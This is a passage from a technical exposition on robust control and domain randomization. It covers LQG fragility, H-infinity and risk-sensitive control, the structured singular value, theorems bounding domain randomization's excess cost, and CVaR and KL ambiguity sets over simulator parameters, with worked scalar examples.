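Since d and f both exceed 4, an actuator 6.25 per cent too strong always destabilizes the system. The margin shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow, and with d and f at 10,000 it is one part in a hundred million. The coefficient of s must also be positive, which gives a lower limit on m that likewise approaches 1. The stability limits of 0.9243 and 1.0625 in Stengel and Ryan's test of this controller are for d = f = 4.

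The instability can be slow. With q and σ both at 1 and an actuator 10 per cent too strong, the state doubles about every 7.6 time units, compared with about every 0.7 without control. But the state still grows without bound, so the long-run cost is infinite.

If m is exactly 1, no controller has a lower average cost than this one, but that average is over the noise in a single system with m fixed. An unstable system has infinite cost, so averaging over a distribution of m that gave any probability to values above the limit would have ruled this controller out.

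It is less clear how often such fragility occurs in practice. In an undated letter to Doyle titled *doyle counterexample*, Skogestad observes that engineers now use LQG almost everywhere, repackaged inside model predictive control, but seldom mention the problem. He suspects that the example is unusual in how the noise enters. With q fixed at 1, he redesigned the filter as if w entered only the second state, where the control also enters, and then raised the assumed intensity of w.

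| Assumed noise | Intensity | Stable range of m |
|---|---|---|
| Enters both states (Doyle) | 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Enters both states (Doyle) | 10¹² | 0.904 to 1.0000002 |
| Enters the second state only | 1 | 0.908 to 1.08 |
| Enters the second state only | 10⁶ | 0.517 to 6.05 |
| Enters the second state only | 10¹² | 0.474 to 167 |

The last range is close to that of the regulator with exact measurements. Assuming more noise therefore makes the design very robust if the noise enters with the control, but fragile if it enters both states. A simple PID controller, which reacts to the error, its integral and its rate of change, tolerated any m above 0.333 on the same system. The fragility comes from optimizing for one exact description of the system, since the system is not hard to control robustly.

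### H-infinity control

In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) argued that a quadratic average suits a disturbance with a single known spectrum, but that many practical problems involve a set of possible disturbances. In audio design, for example, the signal may be a narrow band anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, rather than one broad signal covering the whole range. He also described an uncertain system as a ball of possible systems around a nominal one, and showed that this uncertainty limits how much feedback can reduce the effect of disturbances.

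H-infinity control, which grew out of this work, replaces the average with a worst-case ratio. Let z be an output whose squared size is the running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and let the energy of a signal be the integral of its squared size over time. If T is the controlled system's response from w to z, then

‖T‖∞ = the largest possible value of √(energy of z / energy of w).

For a linear system, the worst-case gain equals the highest peak of the frequency response. LQG in effect minimizes an average over all frequencies, so the resulting design can have a tall, narrow peak if that lowers the average.

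To keep the ratio below a chosen number γ, the engineer solves a game. The controller picks u to minimize, and an imaginary opponent picks w to maximize, the integral of

|z|² − γ²|w|².

The opponent can choose a disturbance of any size but incurs a penalty of γ² per unit of disturbance energy. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the problem with noisy measurements to two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation. A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have stabilizing, positive semidefinite solutions X and Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². The engineer lowers γ until one of these conditions fails. As in LQG, the controller contains an estimator, but this one estimates the state as if the worst disturbance were acting. As γ goes to infinity, the worst disturbance shrinks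 to zero and the controller approaches the LQG one. Başar and Bernhard later wrote a textbook that treats the whole subject as a game.

A scalar case is small enough to solve by hand. A boat lies at distance x from its mooring, its motor gives it velocity u, and a current adds w:

ẋ = u + w, with running cost x² + u².

The position is measured exactly. Suppose that the value of the game from position x is Xx². The controller's best choice is then u = −Xx, the opponent's is w = Xx/γ², and substituting both gives

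1 − X² + X²/γ² = 0.

The controller is therefore u = −kx with gain

k = X = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²).

As γ grows, the gain approaches 1, the LQG gain. As γ falls towards 1, the gain grows without limit. For any gain k, the worst energy ratio is √(1 + 1/k²), so no finite gain brings it down to 1.

### From a norm bound to tolerated model error

A bound on the effect of disturbances also limits the effect of model errors, because a model error acts like a disturbance that depends on the system's own output. Suppose the boat's real velocity differs from the model's by δ₁x + δ₂u, where δ₁x is a current that grows with distance from the mooring and δ₂ is a fractional error in the motor's strength. This difference takes the place of the disturbance w.

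The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which such a loop is stable. If the controlled system amplifies signals from w to z by a factor below γ, and the model error amplifies them from z back to w by a factor below 1/γ, then a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) states the result for any stable linear model error with a gain below 1/γ, including errors with internal dynamics, such as a lag.

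For the boat, the guarantee is easy to check. With u = −kx, the real system is stable if

δ₁ < (1 + δ₂)k.

The smallest pair of errors that destabilizes the boat, measured by √(δ₁² + δ₂²), has size k/√(1 + k²). This is the reciprocal of the worst energy ratio, so the guarantee is tight if both errors are possible. With k = 1, the boat tolerates any combination smaller than 0.71, and with k = 2, any smaller than 0.89. No gain raises this limit to 1, because the motor is dead at δ₂ = −1. For the same reason, the game has no solution at γ = 1.

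The guarantee covers only errors that act on the system where w does, so an engineer worried about actuator error has to include it in w when setting up the problem.

### The structured singular value

A single norm combines all errors into one quantity. The resulting bound can be too cautious when the uncertainty consists of separate parameters, each with its own range, as it often does. Suppose the engineer knows only that |δ₁| and |δ₂| are both at most r. The boat is stable throughout this square if r is below k/(1 + k), which is 0.909 for k = 10. The norm bound guarantees stability only within a disc of radius 0.995, and the largest square that fits inside it has r = 0.704, so the bound does not show that squares with r between 0.704 and 0.909 are also safe.

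The structured singular value, written μ, takes the pattern of the errors into account. The engineer collects the uncertain quantities in a matrix Δ whose blocks on the diagonal are the separate errors and whose other entries are zero. At each frequency, let M be the response that Δ acts on. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with this pattern that makes I − MΔ singular),

and it is zero if there is no such Δ. If μ stays below 1/r at every frequency, the system is stable for all errors of this pattern up to size r. For the boat, the peak of μ is (1 + k)/k, which gives the limit found directly. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, wrote the standard tutorial, with a mass, spring and damper among its examples.

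The extra precision makes the calculation harder. In *Quadratic Stability with Real and Complex Perturbations*, Packard and Doyle study a strong form of stability in which one quadratic energy function decreases for every permitted error. For a single unstructured error, it makes no difference whether the entries are real or complex, and the test reduces to an H-infinity norm. They show that neither is true for structured errors. Physical parameters such as masses are real numbers, and Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* shows that μ is hard even to approximate for these. Engineers instead compute upper and lower bounds on μ, but a wide gap leaves them unsure whether the design is robust. This is one reason to use the sampling tests described earlier.

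### Minimizing the exponential of the cost

Another line of work kept the Gaussian noise but changed what the designer averages. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimized the expected value of an exponential of the quadratic cost, so that very costly episodes count far more than mildly costly ones. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, where C is the total cost up to time T, the criterion is

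(1/T)(2/β) log E[exp(βC/2)], as T goes to infinity.

The number β sets the aversion to risk. For small β, the criterion is approximately

(1/T)(mean of C + (β/4) × variance of C),

so β = 0 gives the ordinary average and a positive β penalizes spread. Jacobson found that the best controller is still linear. Unlike the LQG gain, however, it depends on the covariance of the noise. He also proved that it is the solution to a differential game with no randomness in it. Whittle (1981) extended the theory to noisy measurements, and showed that the controller can still use a modified Kalman filter.

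Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* illustrate the trade-off between the mean cost and its spread with a chain of states driven by noise. The cost penalises control effort and the final value of the last state. Raising β from 0 to 1.25 increased the mean cost by 4.5 per cent, from 0.320 to 0.335, and reduced its standard deviation by 8 per cent. Raising β further to 2 left the mean 20 per cent above its original value and the standard deviation only 10 per cent below.

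If β is too large, the criterion is infinite for every controller, which the slides call "neurotic breakdown". Under a Gaussian distribution, the probability of a disturbance of size s falls like exp(−as²) for some constant a, while the exponential of the cost it causes rises like exp(βbs²) for some b. Once βb reaches a, the exponential rises at least as fast as the probability falls, so the expectation diverges. The controller can reduce b, but only to a limit.

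*On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) derives the same threshold from a game. Over a finite horizon, minimizing the exponential criterion is equivalent to playing against an opponent who chooses the noise sequence to maximize the cost minus a penalty on the size of that sequence. Greater risk aversion weakens the penalty, and below a certain strength the opponent can raise this difference without limit.

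### From LQG to H-infinity with one parameter

Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, connected the two theories. Many controllers may satisfy a given H-infinity bound. The one among them that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the steady-state optimal controller for the exponential criterion. With the noise intensity absorbed into w, the parameters correspond by

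β = 1/γ².

Zhang and colleagues restate a companion result that, when the state is measured exactly, a linear controller has a finite exponential cost if and only if it stabilizes the system and keeps the worst energy ratio below 1/√β. A controller designed only to guard against unlucky noise therefore also has a guaranteed tolerance of model error.

The boat shows the whole path. With white noise of intensity 1, the best gain for the exponential criterion is

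k = 1/√(1 − β),

which is the gain from the game with β in place of 1/γ². A gain k has an average cost of (1 + k²)/(2k).

| β | Gain k | Average cost | Worst energy ratio | Guaranteed model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQG) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5.05 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 1 or more | none | – | – | – |

Increasing β from 0 to 0.5 raises the average cost by 6 per cent and the guaranteed tolerance from 0.71 to 0.82. Increasing it from 0.75 to 0.99 adds about the same amount of tolerance but quadruples the average cost. The theory determines the controller for each β, but the engineer has to choose β.

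The LQG gain, k = 1, has a worst energy ratio of √2, so its exponential cost is infinite for any β above 0.5. At β = 0.5, the cost is close to 2 for a gain slightly above 1 and infinite for a gain just below 1. This jump is a problem for learning methods that adjust k in small steps. In ordinary LQR, the cost rises to infinity as the gain approaches instability, which keeps a method that takes small enough steps from becoming unstable. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk-sensitive cost need not rise to infinity near the boundary of the robust region, so a step that lowers the cost could carry the controller out of that region. They also prove that natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, with suitable step sizes, stay inside the region and converge to the best controller.

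Researchers have extended the exponential criterion beyond this setting, with weaker results. James (1994), in *Risk Sensitive Control*, reports that for nonlinear systems the game appears only in the limit of small noise, and the ordinary average in the limit of small risk aversion. Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, require a linear system's state to reach a chosen spread by a deadline. Their problem lacks the closed-form controller available without risk aversion, but they prove that a unique solution exists close to the risk-neutral one when noise enters through the same channels as the control.

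### Limits of the linear theory

Doyle and colleagues restrict their results to linear controllers and to linear systems whose coefficients do not change with time. A walking robot violates the assumptions about the system at every step. When the hopper's foot lands, the forces on it change abruptly, so a linear model fitted to its flight doesn't describe the landing.

Suppose the boat's motor also has a top speed of 1, and an outward current equals half the boat's distance from the mooring, so that δ₁ = 0.5. By the linear analysis, a gain of 1 is enough. But beyond a distance of 2, the current is faster than the boat, which then drifts away whatever its gain. The linear result holds only while the boat is close enough to the mooring for the motor to produce the commanded speed.

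A neural network policy falls outside the theory for a different reason. The Riccati equations produce a gain matrix, but no corresponding calculation produces a network's weights or its worst energy ratio. An engineer can linearize a trained network around one posture and test the linearized version, but the result applies only near that posture.

Even for linear systems, a controller with a worst-case guarantee can perform poorly on the real system if the uncertainty set is too large. Suppose the boat's motor is accurate but δ₁ may be anything between −D and D, and the engineer minimizes the largest average cost over that range. The worst case is δ₁ = D, and the best gain for it is D + √(1 + D²). If the real δ₁ is zero, this controller has an average cost of √(1 + D²), against 1 for the LQG controller. The average cost is therefore 41 per cent higher than the LQG controller's with D = 1,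 and about ten times as high with D = 10.

The boat has only one unknown parameter, so its worst case is obvious. For a general set of matrices A and B, Fujinami and colleagues describe robust design as computationally demanding even when the controller observes the full state, whereas average-case design can use ordinary gradient methods. They also find that robust design has an advantage when data are scarce, because it can stabilize a system the engineer has measured only roughly.

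## What is proved about domain randomization

Most theorems about domain randomization concern linear systems with quadratic cost, or simulators with finitely many states. The linear results allow the closest comparison with robust control. Fujinami and colleagues use the same experimental data to design three controllers, one each by certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomization. They bound how far each controller's cost on the real system exceeds the minimum.

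### Three controllers from one data set

The system moves in discrete steps,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where w is Gaussian noise. The parameters ξ are the entries of A and B, d numbers in total. The controller observes the whole state and applies u = Kx, and its cost is the same long-run quadratic average as in LQG. Its excess cost is the difference between its cost on the real system and the lowest cost any controller could achieve there.

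The engineer runs N experiments with random inputs and fits A and B by least squares. The data also provide an estimate of the Fisher information F, a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters. The error in the fitted parameters ξ̂ has a covariance of roughly F⁻¹/N, which leads to the confidence ellipsoid

(ξ − ξ̂)ᵀ N F (ξ − ξ̂) ≤ 16(d + ln(2/δ)).

Once N is large enough, this contains the real parameters with probability at least 1 − δ.

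Certainty equivalence uses only the centre of the ellipsoid. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost, taken uniformly over the ellipsoid, and robust control minimizes the largest regret in it, not the largest cost. The robust controller's regret on the real system is at most its largest regret in the ellipsoid, and no other controller has a smaller largest regret. An upper bound on any controller's largest regret in the ellipsoid therefore also bounds the robust controller's regret on the real system.

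### How fast the excess cost falls

When the error e in the fitted parameters is small, the certainty-equivalent controller has an excess cost of about eᵀHe, up to a constant factor. The matrix H measures how sharply the cost rises when the engineer designs for slightly wrong parameters. Averaging over errors with covariance F⁻¹/N gives tr(HF⁻¹)/N, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The bound for robust control instead uses the worst error in the ellipsoid, whose squared size grows with d, and this gives d‖HF⁻¹‖/N.

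If HF⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 1, the trace is 12 and the robust term is 30. The two terms are equal if the cost is equally sensitive in every direction.

| Design | Leading term of the bound | N must exceed a multiple of |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | s¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | s¹¹b¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of s⁴ and 1/r² |

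No method of turning such data into a controller can improve on tr(HF⁻¹)/N by more than a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues prove a version of this lower bound that assumes the system is stable without control. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization both achieve this rate, but the trace is multiplied by 4 in the bound for certainty equivalence and by at least 40 in the bound for domain randomization.

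The result for domain randomization also requires a training distribution that narrows as data accumulate. For a general distribution with covariance V, the bound contains the term 2tr(VH). If the engineer picks a fixed range by hand, more experiments do not shrink this term. Setting V to zero removes the term, but domain randomization then becomes certainty equivalence and loses any robustness it might have added. Fujinami and colleagues chose the uniform distribution on the ellipsoid to spread the parameters widely without slowing the rate.

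All three upper bounds are theorems. The one for robust control improves on an earlier rate of 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is less efficient when data is plentiful, but proving this would require a lower bound on its excess cost, which they don't have.

### How much data the bounds need

The bounds hold only after a minimum number of experiments, called the burn-in. In the table, s is the size of the solution to the Riccati equation, and b is the larger of 1 and the size of B. s is large when even the best controller has a high cost. The table omits constants and factors common to all three designs.

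The exponents come from how accurate the model must be for each proof to work. The proof for certainty equivalence needs an error below s⁻⁵/256. Squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so N must grow like s¹⁰. The proof for domain randomization needs an even smaller ellipsoid.

Robust control needs less accuracy if one controller can stabilize every system in a neighbourhood of the real one. The radius of this neighbourhood is r. More precisely, every subset of the neighbourhood must contain a system whose optimal controller keeps the state's variance bounded throughout the subset. At worst, 1/r² is of order s¹⁰, but it is often much smaller.

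These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be extremely pessimistic. In the scalar example below, s is about 112, so the factors in the table are about 3 × 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence, 4 × 10²² for domain randomization and 2 × 10⁸ for robust control. These factors can be used to compare how rough a model each proof allows, but not to decide how many experiments to run.

The theorem does not show that domain randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that domain randomization's burn-in lies between those of the other two methods. This is hard to prove because a controller with a low average cost over a wide distribution might still have a very high cost near the real system.

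### A scalar example

The real system in their example is x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with Q = 1 and R = 1,000. Only the coefficient a = 1.05 is unknown, and the engineer estimates it as 1.01. The best gain for the estimate is −0.0424. In the model, each step multiplies the state by 1.01 − 0.0424 = 0.9676, so disturbances die out. On the real system, the factor is 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the state doubles about every 92 steps and the long-run cost is infinite.

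For any set of values of a between 0.3 and 1.8, the best gain for the largest value stabilizes the whole set. Robust control therefore avoids the failure if its uncertainty set lies in this range and includes 1.05. This gives a radius r of 0.75, while the general theory guarantees only 2 × 10⁻¹³. Certainty equivalence also tolerates more error than its bound suggests. By direct calculation, any estimate from about 1.016 to well above 2 gives a gain that stabilizes the real system.

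An invented interval shows how the designs differ. Let the uncertainty set run from 0.95 to 1.07, with a uniform training distribution on it. With noise of variance 1, a gain k has the cost

(1 + 1,000k²) / (1 − (a + k)²)

if a + k lies between −1 and 1, and infinite cost otherwise.

| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite | 16 |
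| Domain randomization | −0.093 | 115 | 36 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | −0.101 | 113 | 40 |
| Smallest worst-case cost | −0.142 | 120 | 61 |
| Best gain for each a | −0.106 and −0.009 | 112 | 9 |

If a is really 0.95, certainty equivalence has by far the lowest cost of the four designs. The two robust designs also differ noticeably. Minimizing the largest cost means designing for a = 1.07 alone, since that system has the highest cost, and the resulting controller wastes effort on all the others. Fujinami and colleagues' results for robust control therefore don't automatically apply to the more common worst-case design.

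### Why the average does not accept instability here

With any gain weaker than −0.07, the systems at the top of the interval are unstable, and the average cost is infinite even if those systems make up only a millionth of the distribution. Domain randomization therefore has to stabilize essentially the whole interval before it can trade one system's cost against another's. When returns are bounded, as the hopper's are, the average stays finite even if the policy fails on some systems, so optimizing it does not rule out such failures.

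Because instability has infinite cost, minimizing the average cost rules it out, but the resulting controller can still perform poorly. At a = 1.07, the randomized controller has a cost of about 212, compared with 184 for the minimax-regret controller and 152 for the best possible one. The argument that rules out instability also requires an unbounded cost and an infinite horizon. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a state that grows by 0.76 per cent a step has a finite cost, so minimizing the average can still leave the system unstable if its probability is small enough.

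### Tests on a linear system and a pendulum

Fujinami and colleagues tested the predicted trends on a linear system with three states and three inputs that is slightly unstable without control. They repeated the procedure with 500 random seeds for each amount of data and compared median excess costs. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the rate of certainty equivalence.

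This result fits both the conjectures and the theorems, but it comes from one system, whose cost function puts certainty equivalence at a disadvantage. As in the scalar example, control effort has a thousand times the weight of the state. The optimal controller therefore applies only slightly more control than is needed to stabilize the model, and a small underestimate of the instability can leave the real system unstable. If Q and R were both 1 in the scalar example, the estimate of 1.01 would give a gain of −0.63, and the real system would be stable by a wide margin.

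The robust controller in the test was also an approximation, because Fujinami and colleagues solved the worst-case problem for only 30 systems drawn from the ellipsoid. With 18 unknown parameters and at least nine gains to choose, 30 draws give little assurance about the rest of the ellipsoid.

The second test used a simulated pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. At each step, the controller planned a sequence of torques to keep it upright. Certainty equivalence planned with the estimated parameters, while domain randomization minimized the average cost over 15 parameter values drawn from around the estimate. Over 100 seeds, domain randomization did better with little data, and the two methods then improved at the same rate as data increased. The comparison did not include a robust controller.

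In this test, the cost was a flat 50 per step once the pendulum tilted more than 45 degrees from upright. The average cost was always finite, so minimizing it could in principle have allowed a rare fall. Infinite costs therefore can't explain the advantage of averaging here, although 50 was still a heavy penalty.

### Whether gradient descent finds the best average

Even in the linear case, using the average cost as the objective rules out instability only if the algorithm actually minimizes that average. The algorithm in the linear test samples a fixed set of systems, starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and runs gradient descent on their summed cost. A system that the current gain doesn't stabilize has no finite gradient, so the algorithm leaves it out of that step.

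This can produce a controller whose true average cost is infinite, even when another gain would stabilize every sampled system. Suppose the two sampled systems are a = 0.95 and a = 1.07, and the starting gain is −0.042. Only the first system is stable, so the algorithm uses only its gradient, and descent with small steps weakens the gain to about −0.009. The second system remains unstable, and the algorithm leaves it out at every step, although a gain of −0.1 would stabilize both systems. This failure is less likely with many samples, because systems just inside the limit of stability have steep gradients that strengthen the gain and bring further systems into the sum. Fujinami and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in their experiments with a small enough step size, but they have no proof.

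A second paper does prove convergence, for a different algorithm and under a severe restriction. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the average cost over M sampled systems. For a single linear system, earlier work had shown that the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. Descent therefore cannot stall at a poor controller. With several systems, the individual gradients could cancel while the average cost was still too high. The proof excludes this by requiring the systems to be nearly identical. Their matrices may differ by at most

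1 / (500,000 × b × tr(S)^5.5),

where S is the Riccati solution, and b is now the largest size of B in the family, or 1 if that is larger. Gradient descent then converges to the best average, provided that the initial controller stabilizes every sample and costs at most eight times the optimum.

Discount annealing removes the need to find such a starting point. It multiplies A and B by √γ, with γ so small that every system is stable without control. Gradient descent then finds a nearly optimal controller for these scaled systems. The algorithm raises γ until that controller's cost has grown by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, and repeats until γ reaches 1. The average includes every system throughout. Fujinami and colleagues prove that this takes a bounded number of rounds, again only for nearly identical systems.

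For the scalar example, the restriction would confine a to an interval about 10⁻¹⁷ wide. In their own numerical test, they balanced a linearized pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25, which makes the matrices differ by more than a million times the permitted amount. Annealing still converged in trials with 100 seeds. They found no case where large differences between systems prevented convergence, unless no single controller could stabilize them all. The restriction is therefore probably much stronger than necessary.

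Another bound covers the loss from averaging over M samples instead of the full distribution, with an error that falls as 1/√M. The argument for it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a controller chosen independently of the samples. Here the controller depends on the samples, so the argument appears to need a correction like the one for choosing among many candidates.

Two variants of domain randomization have worked in numerical experiments but have no convergence proof. The first draws a new system for every update, as is usual in practice. In five runs on the linearized pendulum, it reached about the same cost as annealing with 500 fixed samples. The second replaces the average over the parameters with an exponential criterion, which approaches worst-case design as its risk setting grows.

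### Bounds on the sim-to-real gap

For nonlinear systems, Chen and colleagues bound the gap in real return between the domain-randomized policy and the best policy for the real system. They assume finitely many states and actions, and an optimizer that finds exactly the policy with the highest average return over a uniform distribution on the simulators. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the gap over an episode of T steps can be at most T.

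The central argument starts with a reference policy whose gap is at most C in each of M simulators. The domain-randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any one simulator is at most MC. If the simulators are not equally likely, the same reasoning gives a bound of C/q for a simulator with probability q.

This restates the rule for rare regimes. In the earlier hopper example, C is 30 and q is 0.001, so the bound is 30,000. That is ten times the hopper's whole return, so the bound gives no protection.

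The remaining step is to find a reference policy with a small C, which can require memory. Suppose a machine has two commands, only one of which works, and two equally likely simulators differ in which one works. Each step on which the machine receives the working command earns 1, and the current state looks the same in both simulators. A policy without memory can average only T/2 across the two simulators, so its gap is at least T/2 in one of them. A policy that remembers what followed each command can try one, switch if nothing happens, and lose at most 1.

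Chen and colleagues' reference policies do this more generally. If any two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy goes to the informative situations, rules out simulators that don't fit what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. The gap of the domain-randomized policy then grows only with a power of log T. If some simulators are nearly indistinguishable, the bound is of order

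D√(M³T log(MT)),

where D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore tends to zero in long episodes. It can't vanish much faster in general, because for any policy there is a family of M simulators in which the gap is at least of order √(DMT).

The bound is again too large for practical use. With M and D both at 10 and the hidden constant taken as 1, it drops below T only after about 1.7 million steps, while the hopper's episodes last 1,000. A finite D means that the policy can recover from any mistake. Chen and colleagues give an example where it can't, in which the policy makes one irreversible choice among M actions and a different action is right in each simulator. The policy can only guess, so its expected loss is a fraction 1 − 1/M of the achievable return. The hopper is closer to this case, since its episode ends when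 it falls.

For infinitely many simulators, M is replaced by a measure of the family's complexity and by 1/ν, where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. The result also assumes that returns vary smoothly near the real system. A wider training distribution is more likely to include the real system but usually has a lower ν.

### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

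Recorded data from the real machine can concentrate the training distribution near the right parameters. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits a Gaussian distribution over ξ before training starts. Each data point consists of a state, an action and the next state. The method chooses the mean and covariance that maximize

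Σ log E[ p(next state | state, action, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from the Gaussian,

where the sum runs over all data points.

They prove that as data accumulate, the fitted mean converges to the real parameters and the covariance converges to zero. Under mild conditions the convergence is in probability, so the chance of an error above any fixed size goes to zero. With a further smoothness condition it is almost sure, so with probability one the fit eventually gets as close as desired and stays there. Most of the distribution then lies near the real system, and the factor 1/ν in Chen and colleagues' bound approaches 1. In the limit, however, domain randomization again becomes certainty equivalence.

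The theorems don't give a rate, and with limited data the fitted spread can be misleading. The formula averages over ξ separately for each data point, as if the machine's mass could change from one step to the next. The covariance therefore describes apparent variation between steps, not the engineer's uncertainty about one fixed mass. In a scalar linear system with known noise, a standard result on variance estimates implies that the best-fitting spread is exactly zero for about half of all large data sets, even though the mean still contains an error. Fujinami and colleagues instead set the width of their ellipsoid from the estimation error, and the ellipsoid contains the real system with high probability.

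The data also have to be informative. If a robot stood still throughout the recording, many friction coefficients would explain its behaviour equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, without settling on the right one. Training on a wrong distribution from this set could produce a policy that fails as soon as the robot moves.

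### If the real system is outside the family

The main theorems about performance or recovery of the real parameters all assume that some value of ξ reproduces the real system exactly. Fujinami and colleagues assume that the real system is linear and has Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues assume that it is one of the simulators, or close to many of them. Each analysis also assumes that the controller observes the full state. The convergence proof for gradient descent concerns only the average over the simulators, not the real system.

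A flexing leg or an unmodelled motor lag can break the first assumption. H-infinity control can guarantee stability despite such dynamics if their gain is small enough, but the theorems on domain randomization provide no comparable guarantee. Fickinger and colleagues show that even when the assumption fails, their fit converges to distributions that maximize the expected likelihood of the data. These distributions do not necessarily give the policy with the best return on the real system.

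Fujinami and colleagues regard robustness to a wrong model as a key explanation for the success of domain randomization in robotics, but they leave a theory of this robustness as an open problem. Their recommended distribution could reduce it. The ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate whether or not the real system is linear, so with enough experiments the controller becomes the best one for the closest linear fit. A controller trained on a wider distribution might tolerate more of what the model leaves out, although the theorem implies that such a distribution would be inefficient.

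## CVaR and ambiguity sets over simulator parameters

An engineer who doubts the training distribution P can train a policy to maximize average return under the least favourable distribution in a set around P, rather than guess a wider distribution. This approach is called distributionally robust optimization, and the set is called an ambiguity set. Muratore and colleagues point out that restricting the adversary's choice of distribution to this set keeps the resulting policies from being overly conservative. CVaR is a case of this approach, although it is defined using only P.

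### CVaR as a worst average

Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the simulators, but may not make any of them more than 1/α times as likely as under P. Let w(ξ) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of ξ. These factors lie between 0 and 1/α, and they average 1 under P because the new probabilities must still sum to 1. If Q is the new distribution, then

CVaR at level α = min over Q of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Q.

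To prove this, let z = q(α) be the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. For any permitted w, with averages taken under P,

E[wJ] = z + E[w(J − z)] ≥ z − (1/α) E[max(z − J, 0)].

The first step holds because w averages 1. The second holds because simulators with returns above z contribute at least zero to E[w(J − z)], and the adversary can multiply the shortfall in the others by at most 1/α. The right-hand side is the mean return over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR. The adversary attains this bound by setting w to 1/α throughout that fraction and to zero elsewhere.

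The following example has five equally likely torso masses and invented returns for three gaits. The last column gives the adversary's probabilities against the fast gait when α is 0.5.

| Torso mass | Fast gait | Moderate gait | Heavy-load gait | Worst Q for the fast gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 3,500 | 2,900 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 6 | 3,300 | 2,800 | 2,900 | 0.2 |
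| 7.5 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,900 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,800 | 0.4 |
| Mean under P | 2,800 | 2,680 | 2,440 | |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 2,100 | 2,440 | 2,000 | |

No simulator may have a probability above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The adversary assigns 0.4 to each of the two heaviest torsos and the remaining 0.2 to the third heaviest. The fast gait's average under these probabilities is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 2,600 + 0.2 × 3,300 = 2,100, which is also its mean over the worst half of the cases.

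At α = 1 no factor can exceed 1, so Q must equal P and the objective is the ordinary average. At α = 0.2 or below, the adversary can put all the probability on the heaviest torso, and the fast gait scores 1,000. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case on the support of P, meaning the parameter values that P can produce. An uncertainty set Ξ may also contain values outside the support, but these do not affect CVaR at any α.

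Maximizing CVaR is therefore the same as maximizing an ordinary average under a reweighted training distribution. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) shows that, for a broader class of problems, robust optimization with suitable ambiguity sets is likewise equivalent to optimizing a risk measure of the total cost.

However, the new distribution depends on the policy. Suppose the engineer takes the last column of the table as a fixed training distribution and runs ordinary domain randomization on it. The heavy-load gait then has the highest average, 2,860, but it does badly with light torsos and has the lowest CVaR of the three gaits. The weights have to change with the policy, so algorithms such as EPOpt reselect the worst episodes at every update.

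Suppose the lists of policies and simulators are finite and the engineer may mix policies at random. Then, by the minimax theorem, the best robust mixture has the highest average performance under some fixed distribution Q* over simulators, called the least favourable distribution. But every policy in the mixture has that same average under Q*, so ordinary training on Q* could return any of them, including one that fails badly under other distributions.

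### KL and chi-square balls

A limit on the density ratio is one way to say how far Q may stray from P. A more common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL,

KL(Q‖P) = E[ log( Q(ξ)/P(ξ) ) ], with ξ drawn from Q.

It is zero if Q equals P and grows as they diverge. A KL ball contains every Q with a divergence of at most δ, the radius, and the training problem is

maximize over π: min E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Q, over all Q in the ball.

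To find the worst Q for a given policy, one adds λ times the constraint to the average return and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. This gives J(π, ξ) + λ log(Q(ξ)/P(ξ)) the same value for every ξ, and so

Q(ξ) is proportional to P(ξ) exp(−J(π, ξ)/λ).

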